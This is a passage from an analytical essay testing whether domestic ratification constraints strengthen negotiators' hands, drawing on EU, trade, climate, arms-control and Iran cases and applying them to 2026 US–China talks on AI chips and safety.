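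A model's accuracy is also weak evidence that it explains why a deal turned out as it did. In Schneider and colleagues' model, a government that cares a lot about an issue is impatient for a deal, so it has to concede more. In the most accurate model from the wider research project, governments that care a lot receive the largest concessions. Both models predict well despite this difference, probably because both tend to predict compromises and most EU laws are compromises. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, acknowledge that averaging the governments' positions often predicted outcomes better than models with a much better theoretical basis.

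### Loans and trade agreements

Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) offer a different kind of test. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and usually demands policy changes in return, such as cuts to public employment or weaker job protection. Caraway, Rickard and Anner (2012), in *International Negotiations and Domestic Politics*, found that democratic borrowers with stronger labour movements received less intrusive labour conditions.

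This is the clearest support for the conjecture outside the EU, but it has several possible explanations. The borrower may have told the Fund that the unions would bring down the programme, as Schelling would expect. Or the Fund's staff may have worked that out for themselves and left out conditions they thought the government couldn't meet. In either case the government benefited from a real constraint. But a government that depends on union votes may also have disliked the conditions itself and bargained harder against them, in which case the unions' ability to block a deal made no difference.

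Borrowers usually need money quickly, which limits what any constraint can do for them. The political scientists Finke and Bailer, in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, studied the talks on rescuing and reforming the euro after 2010. There were too few independent agreements for a statistical test, so they used case studies guided by bargaining models. At the height of the crisis, governments that could still borrow cheaply did better, while the rising cost of refinancing their debts weakened debtor countries. The early rescue agreements required unanimity, so a debtor such as Greece could formally refuse, but it needed money too urgently to hold out. France, which could still borrow cheaply, shielded the debtors from harsher austerity.

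*Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) compared pairs of countries over several decades. It found that the more veto players there were (domestic actors who can each block a change of policy), the less likely a pair was to form a preferential trade agreement. This supports Putnam's warning that smaller win-sets can prevent deals. It doesn't show whether countries with many veto players got better terms in the agreements they signed.

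### The negotiations that are missing

Most of the other studies have the opposite gap, since they measure the terms of completed deals but leave out failed negotiations. Such a study can find a benefit even if the constraint didn't improve any deal.

Suppose that A negotiates with many foreign governments. Half are generous and will give A 60 points out of 100, and half are tough and will give only 40. Without a ratifier, A signs with all of them and gets 50 on average. Then A acquires a legislature that rejects anything below 55. The generous governments still give 60, but the tough ones refuse to go that high, so those talks fail and A gets 0 from them. A researcher who looks only at signed deals will see A's average rise from 50 to 60, even though no foreign government has conceded anything extra and A's average over all its talks has dropped from 50 to 30.

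Talks that never start create the same problem. If the tough governments know about A's legislature, they may not bother to negotiate, leaving no failed talks for researchers to find. Similarly, a government with powerful unions may stay away from the IMF if it expects harsh conditions, so the loans researchers can study will come disproportionately from cases where the Fund was willing to be lenient.

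The data on everyday EU laws leave out proposals that the European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew or that the Council hadn't decided in time. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén acknowledge that this may have made decisions look more consensual than they are. The Amsterdam data do include proposals that the negotiators dropped, but EU leaders had largely taken two difficult subjects, enlargement and the future budget, off the agenda before the talks began.

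Governments also choose some of their constraints. Koenig, Daimer and Finke (2008) report that ten countries announced referendums during the talks on the EU's Constitutional Treaty. They describe referendums as a powerful way of winning concessions in earlier treaty talks, but suggest that some governments called them because of pressure at home. If governments mostly announce referendums when they already expect to do well, countries with referendums will get better terms even if the referendums have no effect.

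The Constitutional Treaty also shows a problem with measuring gains from the signed text alone. French and Dutch voters rejected the treaty in 2005, and it never came into force. A study of the signed text would still count every concession in it as a gain.

A better study would start from a list of attempted negotiations, record the constraints in place before the talks began, and include what each government was left with when the talks failed. It would still miss negotiations that nobody attempted. Mansfield and colleagues included those by comparing all pairs of countries, but it is much harder to say what terms two countries would have discussed if they never negotiated.

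### From EU partners to rivals

Even a perfect study of the EU might be of little use for understanding talks between the United States and China. EU governments try to agree unanimously even when the rules allow a majority to outvote the rest. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén argue that they do this because an opponent on one issue may be a useful ally on the next. A government that gives way to another with a problem at home can expect the same in return.

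The same habits mean that a government meets disapproval if it presses a veto too far. When Cyprus held out against a settlement on opening membership talks with Turkey in 2004, the French president, Jacques Chirac, reportedly told its leader, "This is not the way we do business in the EU". Cyprus gave way. The United States and China have no comparable routine of trading favours, so either government would probably face less disapproval for refusing, but would also get less sympathy if it asked for help with a difficult legislature.

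EU governments also know each other's politics unusually well. Hug and König assumed that the negotiators at Amsterdam knew roughly what each parliament would accept, and thought this would hold mainly where the same parties negotiate repeatedly. Rivals who know less about each other will find it harder to tell a real constraint from an invented one, which suggests that constraints help less between rivals than inside the EU. But having only two main parties suggests the opposite, because their constraints can't cancel out across a large group. The EU studies can't show which effect is stronger.

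The EU can also get around a domestic veto by letting a country opt out of parts of a treaty, as it did with Britain and Denmark to deal with some of the opposition to the Maastricht Treaty. This would be harder in an agreement to limit AI training, which would achieve little if either the United States or China were exempt.

A veto also gives a country less power if the others can go ahead without it. Slapin argues that vetoes became a source of power in the EU only once threats to exclude a reluctant member were no longer credible. The United States and China could each block a joint limit on training, because neither would accept one that didn't bind the other. The EU is in a weaker position, since the two could sign an agreement without waiting for the European Parliament.

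## Past negotiations on trade, climate and arms

Historical case studies can cover talks that the EU data leave out, such as those between rivals and those that failed. They can also show who mentioned a constraint, when, and what the other side did next. But each case has only one outcome, so historians have to infer what the same governments would have agreed to without the constraint.

### Why leaders seldom tie their own hands

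*Double-Edged Diplomacy*, edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam (1993), is the main comparative project. It collects eleven case studies on subjects that include the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel, the semiconductor trade and IMF loans. One case is the World Economic Conference of 1933, a famous failure, so the book isn't limited to signed agreements. The cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common any pattern is in negotiations generally.

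Evans and colleagues found that leaders rarely tried to tie their own hands, and that the tactic usually failed when they did. Leaders more often tried to stay flexible, or to persuade people at home to accept a wider range of deals.

A chapter by Milner covers two sets of talks between Britain and the United States in the 1940s. The two governments signed an oil agreement in 1944, but small American producers feared cheap imports and federal control of their industry, and the administration withdrew the agreement from the Senate. The governments revised it in 1945 to meet the objections, but the Senate never approved it. Although the terms moved toward the producers, who could block the deal, neither version satisfied them. The talks therefore failed the fourth of the five conditions for leverage, that some deal must be acceptable to everyone who can stop it. The other talks, on civil aviation,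 ended in 1946 with an executive agreement that needed no Senate vote.

Leaders rarely tie their own hands, but this is stronger evidence against the tactic than against the Schelling conjecture, because a leader who would never create a constraint may still gain from one that the constitution imposes. It is still unclear why leaders would pass up an advantage that looks so easy to get.

Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argued that leaders usually care more about their freedom at home than about a somewhat better deal abroad. They therefore prefer to loosen domestic constraints, or "cut slack", and international talks help them do it. Leaders decide which subjects to raise abroad, know better than their critics what other governments would accept, and can defend an unpopular policy as a condition of cooperation.

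Moravcsik treats the yes-or-no vote as a source of leverage for the executive over the ratifier, whereas in most bargaining models it gives the ratifier leverage over the foreign government. If several deals would pass, the executive can bring home the one it likes best, and the parliament cannot choose another. Governments can help each other do this by bargaining in secret, which he calls an executive cartel. He traced the pattern through four European decisions, including the founding treaty of the European Economic Community and the creation of the European Monetary System.

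Moravcsik expected leaders to cut slack when the gains from cooperation, at home and abroad, outweigh the bargaining advantage they give up. This implies that they would tie their hands when they care mostly about the terms of a deal and have little to fear from the people they mobilize. *Untied Hands* (Reiter 2025) describes a similar preference for flexibility in decisions about war.

Moravcsik left agriculture, a central area of European policy, out of his cases. Farmers had privileged access to decisions on agriculture, so governments found it harder to escape their influence. Agriculture also provides the best evidence for the Schelling conjecture.

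### The European Union's record against the United States

In *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) argued that the EU's internal rules explained why it did better against American trade negotiators than most other partners did. The European Commission negotiates for all the members within a mandate from their governments, which then approve or reject the result. The Commission therefore faces many governments, each under pressure from its own farmers, companies and voters, whereas American negotiators face Congress.

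Clark and colleagues' argument relies on a simple rule that places the deal halfway between the least that each side will accept. In the 100-point example, a ratifier who insists on 40 points would raise A's share from 50 to 70 under this rule, but would leave it unchanged under the Nash solution. The rule therefore favours the conjecture from the start. Clark and colleagues also assume that the ratifier doesn't affect the chance of reaching a deal, and their own main case shows how wrong that assumption can be.

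They think bluffing accounts for much of the advantage. Negotiators learn a lot about the people across the table but little about ratifiers who aren't in the room. A negotiator can therefore play the "good cop", who sounds reasonable but says the absent ratifier has to be satisfied. A "bad cop" claims to be the difficult one and promises that any deal they accept will pass at home. The good cop can hope for a larger share but runs a greater risk of getting no deal. More ratifiers should make the good cop more believable, because it is more likely that at least one is strict and harder for foreigners to check them all.

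This also explains why Clark and colleagues find more support for the conjecture than Milner and Rosendorff, who made the executive unsure about its own legislature. Clark and colleagues made the foreign government the uncertain party instead, so a negotiator can mislead it.

The first evidence came from cases under Section 301, an American law that lets the government retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. Duchesne had collected 75 of these cases from 1975 to 1993. The table lists the five largest exporters to the United States among the targets. A ratio of 1 means each side depended equally on selling to the other, and a lower figure means the target depended more on the United States.

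| Target | Cases | Relative US dependence | Adjusted for size of economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20 | 3.34 | 1.03 |
| Japan | 12 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| South Korea | 7 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Canada | 5 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The Americans got more from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan than from the EU. Clark and colleagues attribute this partly to the EU's many potential vetoes, which a Japanese government with a parliamentary majority didn't face. But the EU was also the only target that could survive a trade war about as well as the United States. Duchesne tried to separate the two explanations statistically and still found that the Americans did worse against governments with tighter domestic constraints. The two can't be separated very cleanly, though, because the most constrained target was also the least dependent one. The cases are also a selected group, since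 the Americans probably dropped weak complaints and some governments gave in before a formal case began.

Market size alone does not explain the pattern over time. If it did, Europe would have done badly in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, when the Common Market had six members, and better in the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986. Meunier judges that the Kennedy Round clearly favoured the Europeans and that the Uruguay Round was more even. Dependence on American military protection should also have weakened Europe in the 1960s, although Clark and colleagues admit that Washington may have made concessions during the Cold War to keep Europe on its side. Such concessions could explain the Kennedy Round result without reference to the EU's internal rules.

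They also cite two disputes that John Odell studied for *Double-Edged Diplomacy*. In the mid-1980s the United States won more from the European Community in a dispute over barriers to American animal feed than it won from Brazil in one over Brazil's protected computer industry. This counts against the idea that bigger economies always do better. It counts equally against Clark and colleagues' argument, because the Community, with all its member governments, conceded more.

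### Three attempts at a farm deal

The agricultural talks of the Uruguay Round are a better test, because the EU's internal rules changed during the talks. The United States and the European Community each spent about $25 billion a year supporting their farmers. In 1987 the Americans proposed to abolish all farm subsidies by 2000. The Europeans would consider only short-term measures, since France and others wanted to keep export subsidies and protected markets, and the Commission couldn't offer more than the most reluctant government would accept. A meeting in Brussels in December 1990 was supposed to conclude the whole round, but it broke down over agriculture. Another attempt failed a year later.

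In May 1992 the Community reformed its farm policy. It cut guaranteed prices, compensated farmers and took land out of production. The reform gave the Commission more freedom to negotiate. After the Americans threatened a trade war over oilseeds, the two sides reached a deal that November at Blair House in Washington. The deal would cut the volume of subsidized exports by 21 per cent and spending on them by 36 per cent over six years, and internal price support by 20 per cent. France strongly opposed it but could no longer stop the Commission from agreeing.

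Farmers protested, and the deal became a central issue in the French election of March 1993. The new government demanded changes and threatened to veto the deal. In September the member governments agreed to ask for a "clarification" of it, to monitor the Commission constantly and to approve the final result by consensus. The American negotiators' authority from Congress would expire on 15 December, so they reopened the Blair House deal rather than risk the whole round. The 21 per cent cut stayed, but exporters could start the cut from the higher volumes of the early 1990s, which let the Europeans subsidize more grain in the meantime. A member of the American delegation later called the changes "very significant concessions".

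All five conditions were present only in 1993. In 1990 France had a real veto and the Americans knew it, but there was no deal that both countries would accept. By November 1992 a deal existed, but France couldn't block it. In 1993 France could threaten to block a deal that the Commission wanted, the Americans believed the threat, and another acceptable deal was available. The terms then shifted in the Europeans' favor.

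This is unusually good evidence for the fifth condition, because the Blair House deal shows what the same parties had agreed thirteen months earlier without an effective French veto. Trade between them had hardly changed, but Bill Clinton had replaced George H. W. Bush as president in January 1993, and the expiring authority made delay more dangerous. The rest of the round was also closer to completion, so the Americans had more to lose. The case shows that a restored veto can improve the terms of a deal, but not how much of the improvement came from the veto rather than from these other changes.

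It is also unclear whether Europe as a whole gained. Most member governments had been content with Blair House, and Clark and colleagues themselves say that the deal benefited the majority of them. The winners in 1993 were mainly French farmers and the government that needed their support. The French veto had also helped to delay the whole world trade round by two or three years, which a comparison of the 1992 and 1993 terms would not show.

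Both sides used the good-cop tactic. American negotiators warned that Congress would retaliate unless Europe made large concessions, while the Europeans blamed their more stubborn governments. Congress's deadline had helped the Americans in the Kennedy Round, but here it hurt them because they were the ones who would have to ask Congress for more time.

### Kyoto and the vote of 95 to 0

The United States did not do very well in the Kyoto climate talks, even though its negotiators faced a large and clear constraint at home. In July 1997, five months before the final meeting, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel that opposed any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy. It also opposed limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions unless developing countries accepted specific, scheduled limits in the same period. The resolution wasn't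 legally binding, but a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate.

American negotiators asked for "meaningful participation" by large developing countries and didn't get it. At Berlin in 1995, governments including the United States had agreed that the coming talks would create no new commitments for developing countries. China and India saw no reason to reopen that bargain, since rich countries had produced most past emissions. At Kyoto, developing countries even defeated an article that would have let them take on limits voluntarily.

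The United States accepted a target for 2008–2012 that was 7 per cent below its 1990 emissions, although it had proposed only a return to the 1990 level. Changes in how countries would count gases and forests explain part of the difference. The Americans did win emissions trading, which lets a country meet its target by buying allowances from others, even though the EU had wanted to restrict it. But they had been asking for it before the Senate voted, so the win can't be credited to the resolution. Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

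Kyoto seems to have met the first three conditions. The administration wanted an agreement more than the Senate did, the Senate could block a treaty, and every delegation knew about the vote. But China and India would not accept the limits the Senate demanded. The EU was keen to have the United States in the treaty but couldn't accept those limits on behalf of China and India, which cared much less about whether the Americans joined.

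The 95–0 vote showed foreign governments that the Senate wanted more, but not what would have been enough. Senators who favoured climate action, such as John Kerry, supported the resolution too. Some supporters might have approved a treaty with modest promises from developing countries, while others would have rejected almost anything. In Putnam's terms, the Americans never managed to show that a slightly better deal would pass.

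A single failure like this refutes the claim that a visible, united legislature always wins concessions. But it doesn't establish that the Senate made the terms worse, because without the resolution the administration might have settled for much the same text, and the Senate might have rejected it anyway.

Other countries gained more from Kyoto's approval rules than the United States did. The protocol could take effect only if developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions ratified it. After the United States, which accounted for 36 per cent, withdrew, Russia could block the protocol alone and Japan could block it with a little support from other countries. In 2001 both won larger allowances for the carbon their forests absorbed. They didn't need a parliament that was hard to satisfy, because they could block the agreement themselves and the EU wanted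 it more than they did.

### Paris and the agreement designed to avoid a vote

By 2015 the Senate was no more willing to approve a climate treaty, but other governments had learned from Kyoto and tried to write an agreement that wouldn't need its approval. The United States already belonged to the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had made clear at the time that later agreements with binding emission targets would need another vote. Barack Obama could therefore join the new agreement by executive agreement only if it didn't impose such targets or large new payments.

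Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who chaired the Paris climate talks, said publicly in June 2015 that the US Congress would refuse the agreement if it got the chance, and that negotiators had to find a formula that avoided this. Foreign negotiators rarely show so clearly that they believe another country's domestic constraint is real.

The EU had wanted legally binding targets, but under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. Each country must submit its target, report on its progress and set a new one every five years. A promise of $100 billion a year for developing countries went into a separate decision with less legal force. On the last day, the Americans noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets to cut emissions, where they had expected "should". The French chair treated this as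 a drafting error and changed the word, and the other governments accepted the change.

That change is the easiest concession to trace to the Senate, because the difference between the two words mattered mainly to American lawyers. The looser form of the agreement as a whole also had support elsewhere. China and India didn't want an international body to set their targets, and the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009 had already moved the talks toward voluntary pledges. Obama's negotiators also liked voluntary pledges because they brought in the developing countries that Kyoto had left out. On binding targets, the first four conditions were met if Obama would have accepted such targets without the Senate, which is uncertain. The fifth was probably met on some of the wording and the treatment of money, but the agreement might have let countries set their own targets even without the Senate.

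The Senate's demands before Kyoto would have been expensive for China and India, which would have had to limit their emissions. In Paris, the Americans needed other countries to accept a weaker American obligation, and those countries got weaker obligations in return. A ratifier who wants its own country to promise less is easier to satisfy than one who wants other countries to promise more. Senators who insist that China accept a strict cap on AI training would be asking for something closer to what the Senate demanded before Kyoto.

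Paris also complicates the idea that a strict ratifier gets what it wants. The threat of a Senate vote helped American negotiators win a looser text, which then let Obama join without the Senate's approval. This combines tying hands, or using a domestic constraint as leverage abroad, with what Moravcsik called cutting slack, or escaping that constraint at home.

The other governments got an American signature in return, but it was easy to withdraw. According to *Why are some international agreements informal?* (2009), treaties put a country's reputation behind its promises, whereas governments choose less formal agreements partly to avoid visible pledges and the obstacles of ratification. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020, because a country had to wait three years before giving notice and another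 year before leaving. Joe Biden rejoined within months. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left for the second time a year later. Congress didn't vote on any of these steps.

A Senate vote might not have prevented this. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved it thirty years earlier. But an agreement that could win 67 senators would need supporters in both parties, and a new president would probably find it harder to abandon. Other governments helped design an agreement that avoided the vote, so they also gave up the evidence of lasting support that a successful vote would have provided.

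### Two legislatures and the START II treaty

In some arms control negotiations, both sides face serious opposition at home. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed the START II treaty in January 1993 to cut US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the US Senate approved it three years later. The treaty never took effect, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a review of security agreements that might guide AI governance.

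The Russian parliament waited until 2000 to approve START II, and provided that the treaty would take effect only if the US Senate also approved a set of 1997 agreements that would preserve limits on missile defence. Many Republican senators opposed those limits, and President Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II.

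Each legislature could block the treaty, and each government could see what the other's legislature wanted. No version satisfied both, as in the example where one ratifier demands 60 points and the other 45. The Russian parliament gained no concession on missile defence by setting its condition. It may not have wanted one badly, since some of its members disliked the treaty and would have been happy to see it fail.

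### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors in return for relief from economic sanctions. American critics of the deal had more power over what happened to it afterwards than over whether it was signed.

In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that Congress regarded any deal it hadn't approved as merely an executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and said that a change of government wouldn't release the United States from its obligations. The negotiators announced the outline of a deal less than four weeks later.

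A negotiator who claims to have tied hands normally warns the other side that he can't accept less, which gives it a reason to concede more. The senators' letter, however, warned Iran that Obama couldn't deliver what he was offering. Such a warning makes the American offer less valuable, so it gives Iran a reason to concede less or ask for more in return. The letter fits Putnam's point about unreliable partners better than Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

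The senators also couldn't block the deal as they could a treaty. Kerry, by then secretary of state, told a House committee that summer that it had become practically impossible to get treaties through the Senate. The administration described the deal as a set of political commitments, which are less formal than even an executive agreement. Congress passed a law in May that gave it time to review the deal and vote to disapprove it, but Obama could veto the disapproval. He needed only 34 senators to sustain his veto, the same number that opponents need to defeat a treaty. In September, 42 senators kept the disapproval from reaching a final vote.

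Iran's negotiators had hardliners of their own, in parliament, the Revolutionary Guards and the press. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could stop any deal. In June 2015 he publicly demanded that the other side lift economic sanctions as soon as the deal was signed, and rejected limits lasting ten years or more and inspections of military sites. The final deal did not fully meet any of these demands. Sanctions relief came only in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its first steps. Some limits were to last fifteen years, and a dispute procedure could lead to inspections at military sites. Iran's parliament approved the deal anyway in October 2015.

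Khamenei may have been bluffing or may have announced extreme demands so that the negotiators could give some of them up. It is also unclear whether he acted as a ratifier. The first condition requires the negotiator to want a deal more than the domestic actor does, but Khamenei had approved the talks and set their limits, and he could redefine those limits afterwards. When the same person directs the negotiators and threatens to reject their work, outsiders can't easily tell whether the negotiators face a real constraint or are following instructions.

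Iran did win an important concession, the right to keep enriching uranium on its own soil, even though the UN Security Council had once ordered it to suspend enrichment. Its hardliners might have made this concession necessary, but Iran's improved prospects without a deal would explain it on their own. Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges in 2003 to about 19,000 a decade later, and could have built more if the talks had failed.

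Obama wanted the deal more than the 47 senators did, but they couldn't block it, and Iran's public response gave no sign that their threat would change the terms. Someone in Iran could certainly block a deal, but that threat is only weakly linked to the final terms. The case therefore gives little support to the conjecture for either country. It doesn't rule out an effect, because both governments may have privately rejected some proposals on the ground that they would never survive opposition at home. Only records from inside the talks could show whether that changed anyone's offer.

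The senators' prediction came true in May 2018, when Trump withdrew from the deal and began to restore sanctions. As Wasil and colleagues report, his administration objected that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and didn't cover its missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it cut back its compliance as American sanctions grew. If critics with such demands had held a veto in 2015, the Americans might have won stricter terms, but the talks might also have failed.

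Iran had taken the risk Putnam described by acting first and depending on politics abroad for its reward. It had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed thousands of centrifuges before the main sanctions relief began. When talks on reviving the deal started in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president. American negotiators replied that no president could bind a successor, and the talks stalled in 2022 over this and other disputes.

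## The United States: Congress, industry and the security agencies

The United States fits the Schelling conjecture only partly. Donald Trump likes making deals with China, most of Congress wants to sell China fewer AI chips, and a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. But nothing that Trump and Xi Jinping are known to have agreed on AI in 2026 needed a vote. Trump is also more reluctant to limit AI itself than some of the legislators who want a say.

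### Who can block what

A president can avoid the Senate vote on a treaty by making an executive agreement or holding non-binding talks. Either would be enough for sharing information about accidents. A cap on training is harder because it would have to bind American companies, and no existing law clearly lets a president limit the size of the models they train in the United States. Congress would probably have to pass such a law, and most bills need 60 votes under the Senate's usual rules.

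Inspections would probably need a law too. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress passed an act that let international inspectors into private American chemical plants. The act also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI law had a similar clause, the security agencies could keep inspectors out of a data centre just by convincing the president.

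A president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty but can loosen chip export controls alone. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, but as Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Congress has delegated the control of exports to the executive. To stop a president from loosening the controls, Congress has to pass a law, and if the president vetoes it, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. This means 34 senators who support the president are enough to sustain the veto, whereas 34 who oppose the president are enough to block a treaty.

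This makes a large difference in the 100-point example. Suppose the least that each senator would accept for the United States ranges evenly from 1 to 100 points across the Senate. China knows these minimums, and without a Senate the two governments would split the points equally.

| How the president makes the deal | Senators needed | Least the US must get | Split (US–China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| treaty | 67 | 67 | 67–33 |
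| deal that needs a new law | 60 | 60 | 60–40 |
| executive action, protected by a veto | 34 | 34 | 50–50 |

The same 100 senators gain the United States 17 points on a treaty and none on an executive action. Real senators aren't spread so evenly, and the House also votes on laws, but the three rows should stay in the same order.

A president who wanted leverage could therefore promise to submit an AI agreement to the Senate. But Beijing could propose a looser agreement that needs no Senate vote, as other governments did at Paris, so it would have reason to doubt the promise.

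Some limits are already law. Zhang (2026), in *A Congress Approaching Midterms that Reacts to Turbulent U.S.-China Relations*, describes the annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2025. The act restricts American investment in sensitive foreign technology, including AI and advanced chips, and limits the use of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the defence department and the intelligence agencies. Trump couldn't offer Xi their repeal without going back to Congress, so these measures are the closest American equivalent to the statute in Schelling's essay. The executive still has some freedom, because it decides how strictly to enforce the investment rules.

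### The record of 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put this into effect on 15 January. It began judging applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (BIS, 2026). The rule capped sales to China at half of each chip's American sales. By Khawam's figures, the cap still allowed sales equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice Chinese factories' expected output for the year.

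Congress reacted within a week. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block these sales. By June members of both parties had introduced more than 20 bills to keep advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, away from China, according to The Star's *Trump's China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration*. At an event on 25 June the Republicans Brian Mast and Jim Banks, sponsors of the two best-known bills, both said the support was broadly bipartisan. But neither bill had become law, according to *JUST IN* (2026) from Banks' office.

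Trump met Xi three times during the year. The first summit, in Beijing in May, left export controls and advanced chips mostly untouched. At the end of that month, BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported that the requirement dated from 2023, so the guidance ruled out a convenient interpretation of an existing rule.

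The second summit, in Washington in September, produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The two governments promised to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to alert each other to incidents, but neither promise limits what anyone may build. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that they described the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

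On November 3rd, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. A week later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. On the 16th the administration filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. On the 17th Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China.

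The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Trump told foreign leaders that day that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

It is unclear whether officials held the round of AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November. It was still due on the 17th, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

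### What companies can stop

Nvidia's decision to stop shipping US-approved AI chips to China shows that a company can undo a concession without any vote, because an export permit doesn't oblige anyone to ship. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

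For most of the year Nvidia had pushed in the opposite direction. The January rule followed months of lobbying by its then chief executive, Jensen Huang. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in 2025, but lobbying by the White House and Nvidia helped persuade negotiators to drop it from the final defence act. When Beijing can see an industry lobbying to sell, a president finds it harder to claim that he can't concede.

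AI developers have the opposite interest, since they compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared selling the chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The developers cannot veto exports, so they can only try to persuade those who decide. They would have more influence over an agreement on training limits or inspections, because they own the models, run or rent the data centres, and employ the staff who know what the machines are doing. If a developer resisted an inspection, the inspectors would take longer and find less.

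Outsiders can easily misjudge domestic opposition. Shortly before the committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill online within two days. Their posts used similar phrases, and two shared the same typing error. Khawam reports that the publication Model Republic documented the pattern but didn't identify who had paid for the posts, and that Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. A foreign government that took those posts to reflect Republican opinion would have been surprised when the committee voted 42–2 for the bill.

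### What the security agencies can stop

The November rule shows what officials can do without Congress. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 750 H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

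The House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The administration did part of this by regulation rather than by law. The difference matters a great deal in bargaining, because a president can trade away a regulation but not a statute.

The officials disagreed with one another. Commerce issued the rule, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and ordered its release. The week before, Bessent had said that Commerce was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect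 access to American AI* (2026).

If Trump was right about Lutnick, an agency can soften policy towards China as well as harden it. An official who controls licences can approve them slowly, attach conditions that few buyers can meet, or fail to enforce a rule. Each of these can change what China receives under a deal, whatever the leaders agreed. But all these officials work for the president. Trump could have stopped the Treasury from prevailing over Commerce in November and didn't, so the episode is as much evidence of his own wishes as of the agencies' power.

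The security agencies might have more influence over an agreement on AI limits, because they would have to say whether the United States could detect cheating. A president can overrule an intelligence chief, but the chief may then have to answer questions from senators who are about to vote. This gives the agencies more power over a treaty than over a dialogue or a chip licence.

### Has anyone used these constraints as an argument?

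There is little evidence that American negotiators have cited any of these obstacles when talking to China. Neither the published wording of the September agreements nor Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions an American official telling the Chinese that Congress, a company or an agency had ruled out a concession. Governments seldom publish such remarks, though, so someone may have made the argument in private. Whether American officials have used it with the EU, which they have pressed to loosen its AI rules, is just as unclear. Unless a specific instance can be identified, nobody can check whether the other side changed its terms afterwards.

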